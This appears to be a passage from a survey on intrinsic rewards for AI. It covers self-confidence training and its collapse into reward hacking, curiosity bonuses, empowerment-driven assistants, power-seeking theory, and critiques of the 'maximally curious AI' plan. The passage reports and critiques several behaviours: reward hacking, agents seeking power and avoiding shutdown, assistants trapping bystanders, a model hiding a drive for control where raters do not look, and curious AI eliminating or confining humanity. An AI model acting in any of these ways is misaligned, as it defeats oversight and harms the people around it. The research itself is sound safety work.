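The sharpening theorem treats each problem separately, so it doesn't cover how training on one problem affects the model's answers to others. He and colleagues trained the model on six single problems for which its most confident answers were mostly wrong. Its answers to two other problems, which it had never trained on, changed from wrong to right. In another run they chose 32 problems on which almost every majority vote was wrong, and the model still improved on two maths competitions.

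Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each training step adds up small adjustments from many problems and applies the total to the whole network. In their measurements, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a problem came from that problem's own adjustment. The effect of wrong votes therefore depends on whether their adjustments share a common direction. A hundred adjustments of equal size in unrelated directions move the network only about as far as ten in the same direction.

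To test this, Wilson and colleagues corrupted correct labels and measured how closely the resulting update matched the uncorrupted one, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Reversing 20% of the labels at random left the match at about 1. Reversing the same share based on answer length, so that the errors had something in common, reduced it to 0.29. Majority voting scored 0.997 and Intuitor 0.90. They attribute Intuitor's lower score to its preference for confident answers on every problem, which pushes the network in the same direction each time.

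They also trained a model by majority vote for 20 steps and tested it on 134 hard problems it hadn't trained on. Before training, its most common answer was wrong on 66 of them. After training, 13 of those were right, about three times as many as chance variation would produce. On a broader set of 500 problems, the accuracy of single answers rose by 24 points, compared with 26 for training on correct labels. The accuracy of the majority answer rose much less, from 0.747 to 0.772, while training on correct labels raised it to 0.845. So majority-vote training mostly taught the model to give on its first try the answer it would have given most often over many tries.

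Twenty steps are too few to contradict a collapse at around 1,000. Wilson and colleagues also found that the errors from successive steps added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

### Why collapse takes many problems

Small training sets seem to be safe. In He and colleagues' 600-step runs, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while training on 512 or more led to reward hacking. Training on the 40 problems of a single maths competition improved the model's results on that competition and another. He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the model only locally, and they recommend confidence rewards for adapting a model to a small, specific set of problems.

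Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, gives a more detailed account, which also explains why a collapsing model may end up giving the same answer to every problem. In Ding's simplified model, each of N problems has two possible answers, and $z_i$ is the strength of the network's leaning towards one of them on problem i. On average it changes at the rate

$$\dot z_i=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

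where η is the learning rate, F is the push from the majority vote, ⟨F⟩ is the average push over all problems, and λ measures how strongly a shared tendency, such as a liking for a certain number, affects each answer. The first term is what the network learns about the individual problem, and it shrinks as N grows because each problem gets a smaller share of the training. The second term doesn't shrink, since the shared tendency collects pushes from every problem.

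While the network is undecided on most problems, a slight shared tendency grows. Once it is confident about each problem separately, the tendency dies away. More problems mean more time spent undecided, so above a critical number the shared tendency wins:

$$N_c\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln[F^*/F(a)]}$$

Here δ is the initial size of the shared tendency, F(a) is the push at the network's initial confidence, and F* is the push at the point where a shared tendency stops growing. Suppose the network starts 62% confident on each problem and votes among three samples, δ is 0.01, and λ is 0.3. The critical number is then about 100. Halving λ raises the critical number to about 400.

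Ding tested the idea in a small neural network. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back. But the theory was no better at predicting which runs would collapse than a rule that always predicted collapse, partly because the connections between problems changed during training.

### Attempts to prevent collapse

As a direct remedy, Ding's theory suggests a bonus for keeping the model's answers varied across problems. The bonus stopped the network from giving the same answer to every problem, but the instability then moved to another shared pattern, and accuracy still fell.

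Other remedies reintroduce some outside information. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) studies which problems are worth paying to have labelled when votes supply the remaining answers, and reports that choosing them well substantially reduces collapse. In *JURY-RL* (2026), the majority vote proposes an answer, and a formal proof determines whether it earns the reward. Because the vote selects a single answer, the method needs to check only one candidate per problem.

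He and colleagues had the model check its own work on a number puzzle, where it must combine given numbers to reach a target. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one takes simple arithmetic. The reward became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit the checker, then recovered while real performance kept improving. But the checking was fragile. A base model that hadn't learned to follow instructions succeeded with only one of two wordings of the request to check, while an instruction-trained version succeeded with both.

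### Curiosity as a supplement to checked answers

Another line of work keeps the correct answers and adds a curiosity bonus, because models trained only on correct answers tend to settle on a few ways of solving problems. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, pay for answers that the model itself finds improbable. If r is the reward from the checker and B is the average surprise per token, the total is

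$$\tilde r=r+\omega\,\min\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\,\alpha B\right)$$

The designer sets the weight ω, the scale α and the cap κ. If a right answer earns 1 before the bonus and a wrong one −1, then with ω = 1 and κ = 4, a very surprising right answer earns 1.25 in total and a very surprising wrong one −0.75. A confident answer gets almost no bonus, so confident mistakes receive the heaviest penalty. Without the cap, the model could keep increasing its reward by writing nonsense, which is a version of the noisy-television problem.

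On four maths benchmarks, the bonus raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 48.2 to 50.6. The gain disappeared when Dai and colleagues kept the bonus's weight constant instead of reducing it during training. They also noticed that ordinary training on correct answers, which does not reward confidence, gradually made the model as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. With the bonus, the model remained more confident in its right answers.

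Amayuelas and colleagues deny that this is curiosity, because the model never predicts how anything outside itself will respond.

Other methods from 2025 borrowed more directly from game-playing agents. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes i-MENTOR, which gives a prediction-error bonus only to wrong answers, and MERCI, which estimates how often the model has produced similar reasoning. Deciding whether two pieces of reasoning are similar is hard. When Dai and colleagues tried counting visits, most answers fell into the same few categories, so the counts revealed little about novelty.

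Two methods give the bonus only for correct answers. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) represents each answer as a list of numbers and compares it with the model's other answers to the same problem. A right answer whose closest match has a similarity of 0.9 gets a bonus of 0.1 before scaling, one whose closest match has a similarity of 0.4 gets 0.6, and a wrong answer gets nothing. On six maths benchmarks, this bonus alone raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B by 4.0 points. Combined with a method for restarting hard problems from a promising intermediate step, it raised accuracy from 47.1% to 52.0% and the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts from 66.4% to 73.2%. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) also requires a correct answer, but measures how unlikely the reasoning is according to a frozen earlier copy of the model. Because the copy doesn't change, the standard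 of novelty stays the same throughout training.

*CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) returned to prediction error and applied it to open mathematical problems, where a program can score a solution but nobody knows the best one. A small network predicts how the language model's internal state will change after each token. The model receives a bonus based on the prediction error, but only for tokens that were not its most likely choice. The bonus improved the average result on five of six mathematical tasks, with models of up to 235 billion parameters. The largest gain was on a matrix problem, from 0.785 to 0.928, while on several tasks the difference was tiny. Setting the bonus too high made some results worse than using no bonus.

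CURIO also leaves out the inverse model, which trained the features in Pathak's curiosity module to retain information. Feng and colleagues train the features only to be predictable, and they acknowledge that the network could achieve this by giving every state the same features. CURIO predicts the language model's own internal state, so Amayuelas and colleagues' objection seems to apply here too.

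All these bonuses depend on an outside check to stop the model from gaming the reward. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) lists as an open question how to encourage exploration without such a check while still limiting reward hacking.

### Confidence as the model's own standard

Self-certainty is more internal than any reward for a game-playing agent or a robot. A curious agent compares its forecast with the next screen, while self-certainty uses only probabilities that the model already computes. If being internal were enough to make a standard the model's own, self-certainty would be one of the clearest cases.

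But the researchers chose confidence as a stand-in for correctness. It works at first because the model's earlier training on human text left it more confident when it was right. Training on confidence relies on this connection but does nothing to maintain it. When the connection breaks, the reward keeps rising, and no other signal in the model falls. He and colleagues could see the collapse only because they had the correct answers and plotted accuracy next to the reward. Gershman worried about agents that deceive themselves to get more reward, but here no separate act of self-deception is needed, because the training already rewards the model for growing more confident.

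This partly supports Rafiee and Sutton's view that language models can't evaluate their own outputs without outside signals. A model can evaluate its outputs without them for a while, but its judgment is only as reliable as the earlier training that produced it.

People can also be confidently wrong without noticing, and their opinions are still their own, so the collapse doesn't prove that confidence isn't the model's own goal. But a model that gives the same answer to every problem with complete certainty has succeeded only if its goal is confidence. If its goal is to be correct, it has no way of finding out that it has failed. A person who is sure that thin ice will hold finds out by falling through it, whereas being wrong doesn't reduce the model's reward, which is already close to the maximum.

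## Power-seeking, and attempts to tie self-generated drives to human purposes

Training a language model on its own confidence mostly damages its answers, but an agent that maximises its own empowerment affects other people more directly because it may gain control over things they also want to control. Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep control over one's surroundings beyond what the designers intended. The empowerment formula rewards control whether or not the designers intended it, so the extent of the agent's power-seeking depends on its horizon, sensors and abilities.

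### Power as an end and as a means

According to the familiar argument about power-seeking, even an agent that doesn't want power for its own sake will tend to acquire resources, secure freedom of movement and stay switched on if it pursues almost any goal competently, because these are useful for most goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues gave the argument a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

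Suppose a robot stands at a junction where a corridor on the left leads to one room and a hall on the right leads to three. Every door locks behind the robot, and its reward depends on the room it ends up in. If each of the four rooms is equally likely to give the highest reward, the best room is beyond the hall three times out of four, so the robot goes to the hall under most reward functions. But it then leaves the hall for the best room and gives up the other two.

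An empowerment-driven robot that looks one move ahead also goes to the hall, where it has 2 bits of empowerment because it can stay put or enter any of three rooms. It would have 1 bit in the corridor and none in a locked room. Unlike the first robot, which gives up its options to reach another goal, this one stays in the hall and never enters a room, because its only goal is to have options.

If an agent seeks power only as a means, a designer may be able to make power useless to it by changing its goal or adding a well-placed constraint. When power is itself the goal, the designer can only add a competing reward or limit the agent's reach. Such limits can work well. The robot that looks two steps ahead in an empty room settles near the middle without disturbing anyone. The danger grows as the agent plans further ahead and its world model comes to include other people, at which point it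 also has a reason to avoid being switched off.

### Hayashi and Takahashi's idealised agent

In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue that an ideally intelligent agent seeks power for both reasons, even if its designer gave it only an ordinary reward. They start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of a perfect reinforcement learner. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, weights each one by the evidence, and plans over all possible sequences of actions, which no real computer could do. A 2023 variant, Self-AIXI, replaces the exhaustive planning with learning and uses a weighted mixture of policies, ζ, to predict its own next actions.

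The derivation has four steps:

1. Hayashi and Takahashi give Self-AIXI a penalty for the distance between ζ and the optimal policy, π*. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies agree. If π* always turns left and ζ gives turning left a probability of 50%, the divergence is 1 bit. At 90% it is 0.15 bits.
2. They take the variational estimate of empowerment, which falls short of the true value when the observer guesses the agent's actions poorly.
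3. They use π* as the true probability of each action and ζ as the observer's guess. The shortfall then equals the penalty from the first step, added up over k moves and averaged over histories:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{var}}=I(A;S')-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*_i\,\|\,\zeta_i\big)\right]$$

4. As the agent learns, ζ approaches π* and the penalty shrinks to zero, so variational empowerment reaches its maximum.

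They conclude that power-seeking can come directly from a drive to keep options open, as well as from power's usefulness for earning reward.

The algebra supports much less than this. The fourth step only makes an estimate more accurate. A better guessing network raises the estimate for the unreliable light switch too, but the switch still fails just as often. Likewise, bringing ζ closer to π* closes the gap without moving the agent to states where it has more control. Hayashi and Takahashi get from a better estimate to more control by remarking that maximising reward often requires states with more control, which is the familiar argument again.

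The first term also has a problem, because empowerment is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing actions can achieve, whereas the third step fixes the choices to those of the optimal policy. If that policy always turns left at a junction, the mutual information is zero however many exits the junction has.

The paper's convergence result supports the same conclusion. With enough experience, Self-AIXI earns as much reward as AIXI, so in the long run it should seek about as much power as maximizing reward requires. A separate drive for control could make a lasting difference only in choices that don't affect the reward.

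The result assumes that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, that the agent has unlimited computing power and memory, and that it can approximate empowerment tractably. Hayashi and Takahashi acknowledge these idealisations and report no experiments. Their result therefore gives no estimate of how much power any chatbot or robot in use will seek. It is clear even without AIXI that an engineer who adds an empowerment bonus to a robot gives it a reason to seek control for its own sake.

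### Raising somebody else's empowerment

The same formula looks more attractive if the agent maximises a person's empowerment instead of its own. An assistant usually has to guess what a person wants, and it can do harm by efficiently pursuing a wrong guess. It doesn't need to guess if it aims to increase what the person can do instead.

*Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, 2016) tested a computer-controlled companion in a simple dungeon game. The companion maximised a weighted sum of the player's empowerment (weight 0.5), its own (0.2), and its influence on what the player senses (0.3), which kept it close enough to help. When an enemy was about to shoot, the player's empowerment was highest if the companion faced the enemy at close range or stepped into the line of fire. It was lower if the companion faced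 the player, since the companion could have shot the player too. When the player had more health points than the two steps the companion looked ahead, the companion could not foresee the player's death. The researchers fixed this by linking the player's health to performance.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues started the current work on assistants with *AvE* (2020). Their assistant moved blocks in a small grid while a simulated person tried to reach a goal. To save computation, they simulated random walks by the person and used the variance of the end points as a stand-in for empowerment. If blocks wall the person in, every walk ends in the same place and the variance is zero. The variance rises when the assistant moves a block away.

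Variance is a rough stand-in for empowerment, though, because it measures how far apart the outcomes are and not how many there are. If a person is equally likely to end up in either of two cells ten steps apart, the variance is 25 and their empowerment is 1 bit. If they are equally likely to end up in any of five neighbouring cells in a row, the variance is only 2, but their empowerment is 2.32 bits.

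Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced the random walks with the person's actual behaviour. Their measure, effective empowerment, is the information that the person's present action carries about later states, added up over time with a discount:

$$\mathcal{E}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,I(a^H_t;s^+\mid s_t)\right]$$

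Here $a^H_t$ is the person's action and $s^+$ is a state some random number of steps later. To estimate the quantity above, the researchers train one network to match each situation, including the person's action, with the future that followed it. A second network does the same without the person's action as input. The assistant's reward is the difference between the two networks' match scores.

For example, suppose a person steps towards a door. If they get through 60% of the time after that step, but only 20% of the time averaged over the actions they usually take from the same spot, the assistant receives a reward of log₂(0.6/0.2), or about 1.58 bits, when they reach the other side. If the door is locked, the step makes no difference and the assistant receives no reward, so it has a reason to unlock the door.

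Myers and colleagues also proved that, over a long enough horizon, high effective empowerment guarantees the person a certain average reward. The proof assumes that every state is reachable, that the person chooses better actions more often, and that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states. Because of the last assumption, the guarantee is an average over all possible goals, and it may be worth little to a person with one particular goal.

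In the block world, the new method and the variance method did about equally well with two obstacles. With more obstacles, the new method did much better, and the variance method did worse than an assistant that acted at random. The second test was *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Guessing the person's reward | Variance of random walks | Random assistant |
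|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment did best in every kitchen, but guessing the person's reward was a weak method to compare it with. That method never clearly beat a random assistant and did far worse than one in the cramped room. The test also used simulated people. In one kitchen, the assistant trained on effective empowerment learned to wait until the person put an onion in a pot and then add another, although a second pot was already nearly full. The reward favours following the person's lead in this way, whether or not it is the quickest way to make soup.

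Using actual behaviour also has a drawback. If someone always does the same thing in a given situation, their action carries no information, so the assistant gets no reward for helping them. It could therefore help someone with a firm plan less than someone who keeps changing their mind.

### Language-model assistants

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses predictability to recognise when a person's action makes a difference in writing and programming, where there are no blocks to move. A language model scores human-written text to find the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold. The assistant learns to write that much and then stop. If the threshold is 50% and successive tokens have probabilities of 95%, 90%, 90% and 50%, the running product is 95%, 86%, 77% and 38%, so the assistant writes three tokens and leaves the fourth to the person.

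The idea is that predictable text gives the writer little influence over what happens next, so the assistant can write it and leave the design decisions to the writer. This is a sensible use of the model's confidence, which here only determines where the assistant stops. But predictable text may still involve a decision. For example, a default setting for who can read a file is highly predictable, but someone may badly want to change it.

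Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, use the same mathematics to measure a machine's power. They estimate how strongly an agent's actions affect what happens to it, as a test of general ability that doesn't need a list of tasks. If rewards are spread evenly over states, more empowerment guarantees a higher minimum average reward. The test doesn't measure whether the people around the agent have gained or lost control.

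Ordinary training doesn't seem to protect human control either. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw disempowering replies from an assistant. A preference model, a program that predicts which replies people will like, then picked the best of several candidates. Giving it more candidates didn't reduce the rate of disempowering replies or raise it much, and it sometimes chose such a reply when a harmless one was available. The researchers suggest that people may like these replies in the short term, and they call for preference models that include empowerment as a training signal. Because the prompts were artificial, the test shows a weakness in the scoring but doesn't measure how often it affects users.

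### A door for one person and a wall for another

Suppose a hospital robot works for a nurse whose corridor is blocked by a trolley. The nurse can reach 4 rooms, or 2 bits. If the robot pushes the trolley aside, the nurse can reach 16 rooms, or 4 bits, but the trolley now blocks a patient's door. The number of rooms the patient can reach falls from 8 to 1, or from 3 bits to 0. The robot's reward still rises by 2 bits because it doesn't include the patient's loss.

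Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, found this behaviour in grid worlds with an assistant, a user and a bystander. In one of them, the assistant freed the user by pushing a box into a hallway, where the box trapped the bystander. The assistant could have helped the user just as much by stepping out of the way. The user and bystander weren't competing, since both could stand on the goal square at once and each earned a separate reward for reaching it.

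The result held for four measures of the user's options, including sampled empowerment and the variance of random walks, and for assistants with different abilities. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the user less and harmed the bystander about as much. Another, which had no body and could freeze the bystander for four steps, learned to do so increasingly often during training, although its reward had no term for the bystander. The people in these grids couldn't walk through each other, so a wandering bystander presumably got in the user's way.

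Yang and colleagues then moved the key and the goal in the first grid to make 110 versions. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where the assistant couldn't push the box. The researchers had designed the layout by hand, with a narrow passage and a trapped user. They acknowledge that the harm occurs only in layouts with this kind of bottleneck, though the user doesn't have to start out trapped.

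An obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 harmful layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly lowered the user's reward. In the hospital, moving the trolley would lower the sum from 5 bits to 4, so the robot would leave it in place even if the nurse was running to an emergency.

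Adding bits has the advantage of favoring people with fewer options. Doubling a person's options adds one bit whether they go from 2 rooms to 4 or from 16 to 32, so a robot with one extra room to offer would give it to the person with fewer. But the sum doesn't account for the fact that the nurse needs to get out and the patient is asleep. Yang and colleagues also doubt that adding bits would work with many bystanders, because the assistant would have to know what actions each of them could take.

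### Having options and wanting them

People often want things that reduce their options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child. The parents will have fewer holiday options, but nobody wants an assistant that tries to stop them from having the child. Promises and marriages also reduce people's options, and someone who asks a friend to hide their cigarettes is deliberately giving up some control.

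The problem already exists in a simple grid environment. If the person's goal is in a corner, reaching it lowers their empowerment, so an assistant rewarded for that empowerment, with no information about the goal, has a reason to block the corner with a box. The assistant could also hand the person a dial with many positions when they wanted it to open a door. Effective empowerment gives some protection because it depends on what the person actually does, but only if the person has been free to act as they wanted.

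A method that doesn't guess people's goals still assumes something about what they want. It replaces many possible wrong guesses with a single guess that more control is better, which is probably right for someone stuck behind a wall and wrong for someone about to commit to something.

A designer chooses whose empowerment to reward. Myers and colleagues point out that changing the sign of the reward produces an agent that reduces a person's control, and they suggest that someone could use such an agent against political opponents.

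### Purposes for robots that learn by themselves

Roboticists face a similar difficulty with curiosity. A household robot that follows its curiosity can cope with situations its designers didn't foresee, but it may spend weeks learning skills nobody needs, or break crockery while practising. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) call this the autonomy-alignment problem in *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework*. A robot should pursue what people want and avoid what they forbid, while still finding on its own goals and skills that nobody thought to specify.

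Their framework separates what people want in general from what that amounts to in a particular place.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human purpose | What a person wants, wherever the robot is | Sort fruit into containers |
| Mission | The robot's learned version of a human purpose | Sort fruit into containers |
| Need | A purpose that the designer builds in | Keep the battery charged |
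| Robot goal | What a purpose requires in one particular place | Bananas in the basket, pineapples in the crate |

A robot and a human are aligned on a purpose when their goals correspond to the same states of the world, even if they represent those states differently. A robot can acquire a mission from a spoken instruction, though it may understand the words differently from the user, or from examples of results that satisfied the user, though it may generalise wrongly. It also has to find out which goals serve the mission in a new setting such as an unfamiliar kitchen, learn the skills to reach them, and decide between purposes that conflict.

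For that decision, Baldassarre and colleagues suggest weighting each purpose's utility by a priority:

$$U=\sum_i \pi_i\,u_i$$

In their illustration, a robot has a need to recharge, with a priority of 2, and a mission to visit a smiling person during the day, with a priority of 10. It will recharge by day only if charging has more than five times the utility of a visit, so its battery may run out. At night, it passes a sleeping person by chance. The user lowers the mission's priority to 5 and gives night visits a negative utility. The robot will now recharge by day if charging has more than 2.5 times the utility of a visit. It visits by day, recharges when it has to, and leaves people alone at night. The scenario is imagined, and it depends on the user noticing each fault before the fault does any harm.

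In the framework, curiosity is one more need, with a utility that rises as the robot learns. A human purpose can direct it. If a user says "sort the fruit", one good arrangement is enough. If the user says "learn to manipulate fruit", the robot should master as many arrangements as it can, because the user will choose among them later. A robot that can reliably produce only one arrangement out of ten fully satisfies the first request but scores 0.1 on the second.

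*Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre, 2025) tested this with a simulated robot arm, three coloured cubes and two boxes. The user told the robot to learn to manipulate blue objects, or green ones. A language model identified the relevant cube, and the arm started each session near it. The reward had three equal parts. One was for curiosity, measured by disagreement among several predictors, and the other two were for getting within 15 centimetres of the cube and for lifting it at least 5 centimetres.

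The robot did better with the chosen cube than two robots that explored without a purpose, and somewhat worse with the other cube. It also learned to pick up the chosen cube and place it in a box, which the others never began to learn. Two thirds of the formula rewarded handling that cube, so the improvement in reaching it isn't surprising. The pushing and placing are better evidence, because no part of the reward was specifically for them, but there were only three training runs for each purpose. The experiment tests whether a purpose can focus a curious robot. It doesn't test whether a purpose can restrain one, because nobody told the robot to avoid anything.

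Baldassarre and colleagues leave the details of ethical limits to later work, though their framework can represent them as purposes with negative utility. The framework also allows a robot to invent missions that support its existing needs. A robot that has to keep its battery charged might invent the mission of keeping people away from the charger, which would be seeking power as a means of meeting that need. A rule against obstructing people would prevent this only if it had a high enough priority and the robot recognised the behaviour as obstruction.

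### Approval on top of a hidden drive

The purpose framework puts human wishes into the same calculation as the robot's own drives. Developers of language models mostly add human wishes afterwards, by training the model to produce replies that people approve of. Hewson (2024) warns in *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines* that if the model already has a drive for empowerment, this training could make things worse by changing how the model appears without removing the drive. The model would then learn to look selfless while secretly pursuing power.

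For example, suppose an action brings the model control worth 1 unit of reward, and raters take away 3 units if they notice. The action still gains reward on average whenever the chance that they notice is below one third. Training would then suppress the action only where raters look closely. A reward for control and a penalty that depends on detection are enough to produce this pattern, even if the model has no plan to deceive raters.

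Hewson supports the warning with an analogy to people whose inner motives conflict with outside pressure, and reports no experiment. The premise is also doubtful for ordinary language models. Hewson counts their initial training, in which they learn to predict data without human labels, as a kind of intrinsic motivation, but a reward for predicting text isn't a reward for control. The argument applies better to a system whose designers combined an empowerment bonus with approval training, and there it is a good reason to test behaviour that raters don't normally see.

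Hewson's remedy is an added intrinsic reward for kindness, which he defines as maximising another person's reward. Since the model has no access to that reward, it uses its own as a substitute. It answers a message, writes the other person's next reply, swaps the names, and scores the conversation as if it were the other person. Training then favours answers that score well.

This again relies on a guess about what people want, and a crude one, because the model assumes that everyone wants what it wants. Hewson admits this and thinks a real solution needs a model of other minds. If the model has a drive for control, it would assume that people want control too, and its kindness would become an attempt to empower them, with the difficulties that Myers and Yang found. The reward also counts only the person in the conversation. If that person asks for help in harming someone else, the formula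 doesn't represent the victim, who is in the same position as the patient behind the trolley.

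## The proposal to make AI safe by making it maximally curious

Elon Musk has proposed making AI safe by making it curious, whereas Hewson would give it a drive to be kind. In July 2023, introducing his company xAI in a talk on Twitter, Musk said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, quotes his reason that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He preferred this to programming moral rules, because somebody would have to decide whose morality to program. He also worried that teaching an AI what is good teaches it what is bad, so a small slip could turn one into the other.

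### From understanding the universe to keeping people

Musk gave the fullest version in February 2026, when Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him on the Dwarkesh Podcast. The argument has five steps:

1. AI will become so much more intelligent than people that they can't stay in control of it. They can only try to give it good values.
2. xAI's mission is to understand the universe, and its chatbot, Grok, should adopt that mission as its own.
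3. Understanding requires minds, so the AI will want intelligence to last, spread and take many forms.
4. Understanding also requires accurate beliefs, so the AI has to seek the truth.
5. An AI that is curious about everything will want to see how humanity develops, and will therefore keep humanity going.

Patel pressed Musk on the last step. Musk replied that Mars is "kind of boring" compared with Earth. He said that an AI that eliminated humanity would gain only a few more robots like the ones it already had, and would never find out what people might have become. He added that these were only probabilities.

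Musk has since repeated parts of the argument. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, relays a report that Musk told employees in August that AI would inevitably become impossible to control, and that this was why his company had to build it first. Landymore objects that it can't matter who builds something nobody can control. The podcast suggests that it could matter, because whoever builds the AI may still get to choose its values. In October, Musk told the biographer Walter Isaacson that the most important principle for a safe AI was to pursue truth and be curious about the universe, according to a translation in Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026).

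In an interview from 1 December, translated in *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) on the Chinese site Huxiu, Musk also suggests that an AI could aim to maximise humanity's overall freedom of action. This resembles the goal of assistants that earn reward for people's empowerment, and it has the same weakness, since total freedom can rise while some people lose theirs. It is also a separate goal from curiosity, and the AI wouldn't need a second goal if curiosity alone guaranteed a good outcome for people.

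### A mission and a training signal

None of these statements describes a curiosity reward. When Patel asked how xAI would stop its models from reward hacking, Musk named two methods. One is to test the AI's designs against physics, because a badly designed rocket blows up regardless of what the AI says about it. The other is to build "debuggers" that trace a mistake or deception back through the model to its origin in training. A reward for a rocket that flies is extrinsic, since it depends on a result somebody asked for. As far as Musk has explained it, "curious" describes what he hopes the AI will value. xAI may still use a curiosity bonus in training, as other developers do in addition to rewards for checked answers, but Musk hasn't said so.

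That leaves a gap between steps 2 and 3, because a company can adopt a mission without its model adopting it too. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would kill everyone, consider this the first problem with the plan. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, their online supplement, describes how Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations after xAI instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. Because xAI used a written instruction rather than a reward for curiosity, the episode is weak evidence about what such a reward would do. But it does show that a developer can have little control over how a model interprets a request for truth.

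Three days after Musk's talk, Scott Alexander described a subtler version of the problem in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Suppose trainers reward an AI whenever it acts curious, and it goes on to find lost Mayan cities and send probes to the moons of Neptune. It would pass every test of curiosity, but it might have learned to want certainty about the position of every atom in the solar system, which is easiest to achieve if the solar system is empty. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because children would complicate what it is studying. Alexander also argued that if Musk's worry about reversal is a good objection to moral training, it applies to curiosity as well, where a reversal would produce an AI that prefers moon dust to cities.

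### Fruit flies, chimpanzees and rocks

Even if xAI could make an AI exactly as curious as it wanted, the AI could be interested in people without caring about them. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, Alexander writes, but "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or keep half of humanity miserable as a control group. It might satisfy its curiosity and move on, as scientists did after raising colonies of contented rats. It might also find it more efficient to dissect a few thousand people, work out the general principles and simulate the rest.

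Asked a similar question on the podcast, Musk replied that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have set aside protected areas for them. A defender could add that a biologist who wants to know how chimpanzees live in the wild has to leave them there, because captivity changes their behaviour. Similarly, an AI that wanted to know how a free civilisation would develop would have to leave it free. But this reason for leaving people free applies only to an AI with that particular question. Scientists have also kept chimpanzees in laboratories to study questions that were easier to answer there.

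Yudkowsky and Soares object that happy, healthy, free people are not an efficient way to produce truths. This partly misses Musk's point, since he values people as something to study and not mainly as researchers. But the objection still applies to people as a subject of study, because they use land and energy that the AI could use to study something else. Suppose a given amount of energy yields 1 unit of knowledge from studying Martian rocks, 10 from studying humanity, and 50 from studying creatures the AI has designed to be informative. An AI that maximises knowledge would choose the creatures, even though humanity is much more informative than the rocks. Patel made this objection on the podcast, and Zvi Mowshowitz also makes it in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026).

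Musk's best answer is that an AI would gain little from more of what it already has. If the AI controls a galaxy, humanity takes up a tiny share of its resources and provides information that it can get nowhere else, so it could keep people even if it found its own creatures more interesting on average. Mowshowitz replies that an AI that wanted variety could make its robots different from each other. Even if Musk is right, the AI would have a reason to keep a sample of humanity, or perhaps a good recording, but not to keep eight billion people or let them live as they like.

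Mowshowitz also objects that a universe without people is easier to understand. An AI trying to predict humanity's future would have the easiest task if there were no humans. Whether the AI would pursue this outcome depends on exactly what it is rewarded for. Suppose eight people each toss a fair coin every morning to choose between two doors. An agent rewarded for new information gains 8 bits a day by watching them. An agent rewarded for certainty can earn its reward by locking one door in each pair, because it then knows which door each person will use.

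The agent that seeks new information runs into the noisy television problem again. Alexander notes that by some definitions of complexity, people are more complex than moon rocks, but random noise is more complex than people. An AI using such a definition might replace people with noise. The proposal therefore needs a formula that rewards learning and ignores noise, and theorists have developed one.

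### Agents that want only knowledge

In papers from 2011 and 2014, the computer scientist Laurent Orseau worked out what an ideally rational agent would do if knowledge were its only goal. These knowledge-seeking agents need no outside reward. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of them, explains that they are appealing partly because knowledge is an objective quantity once a designer has fixed the hypotheses and their starting probabilities, whereas reward points are arbitrary.

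The agent starts with many hypotheses, each a complete account of how its observations depend on its actions. Write $w_\nu$ for the probability it gives to hypothesis ν. Its forecast for an observation x is the weighted average of what the hypotheses predict:

$$\xi(x)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x)$$

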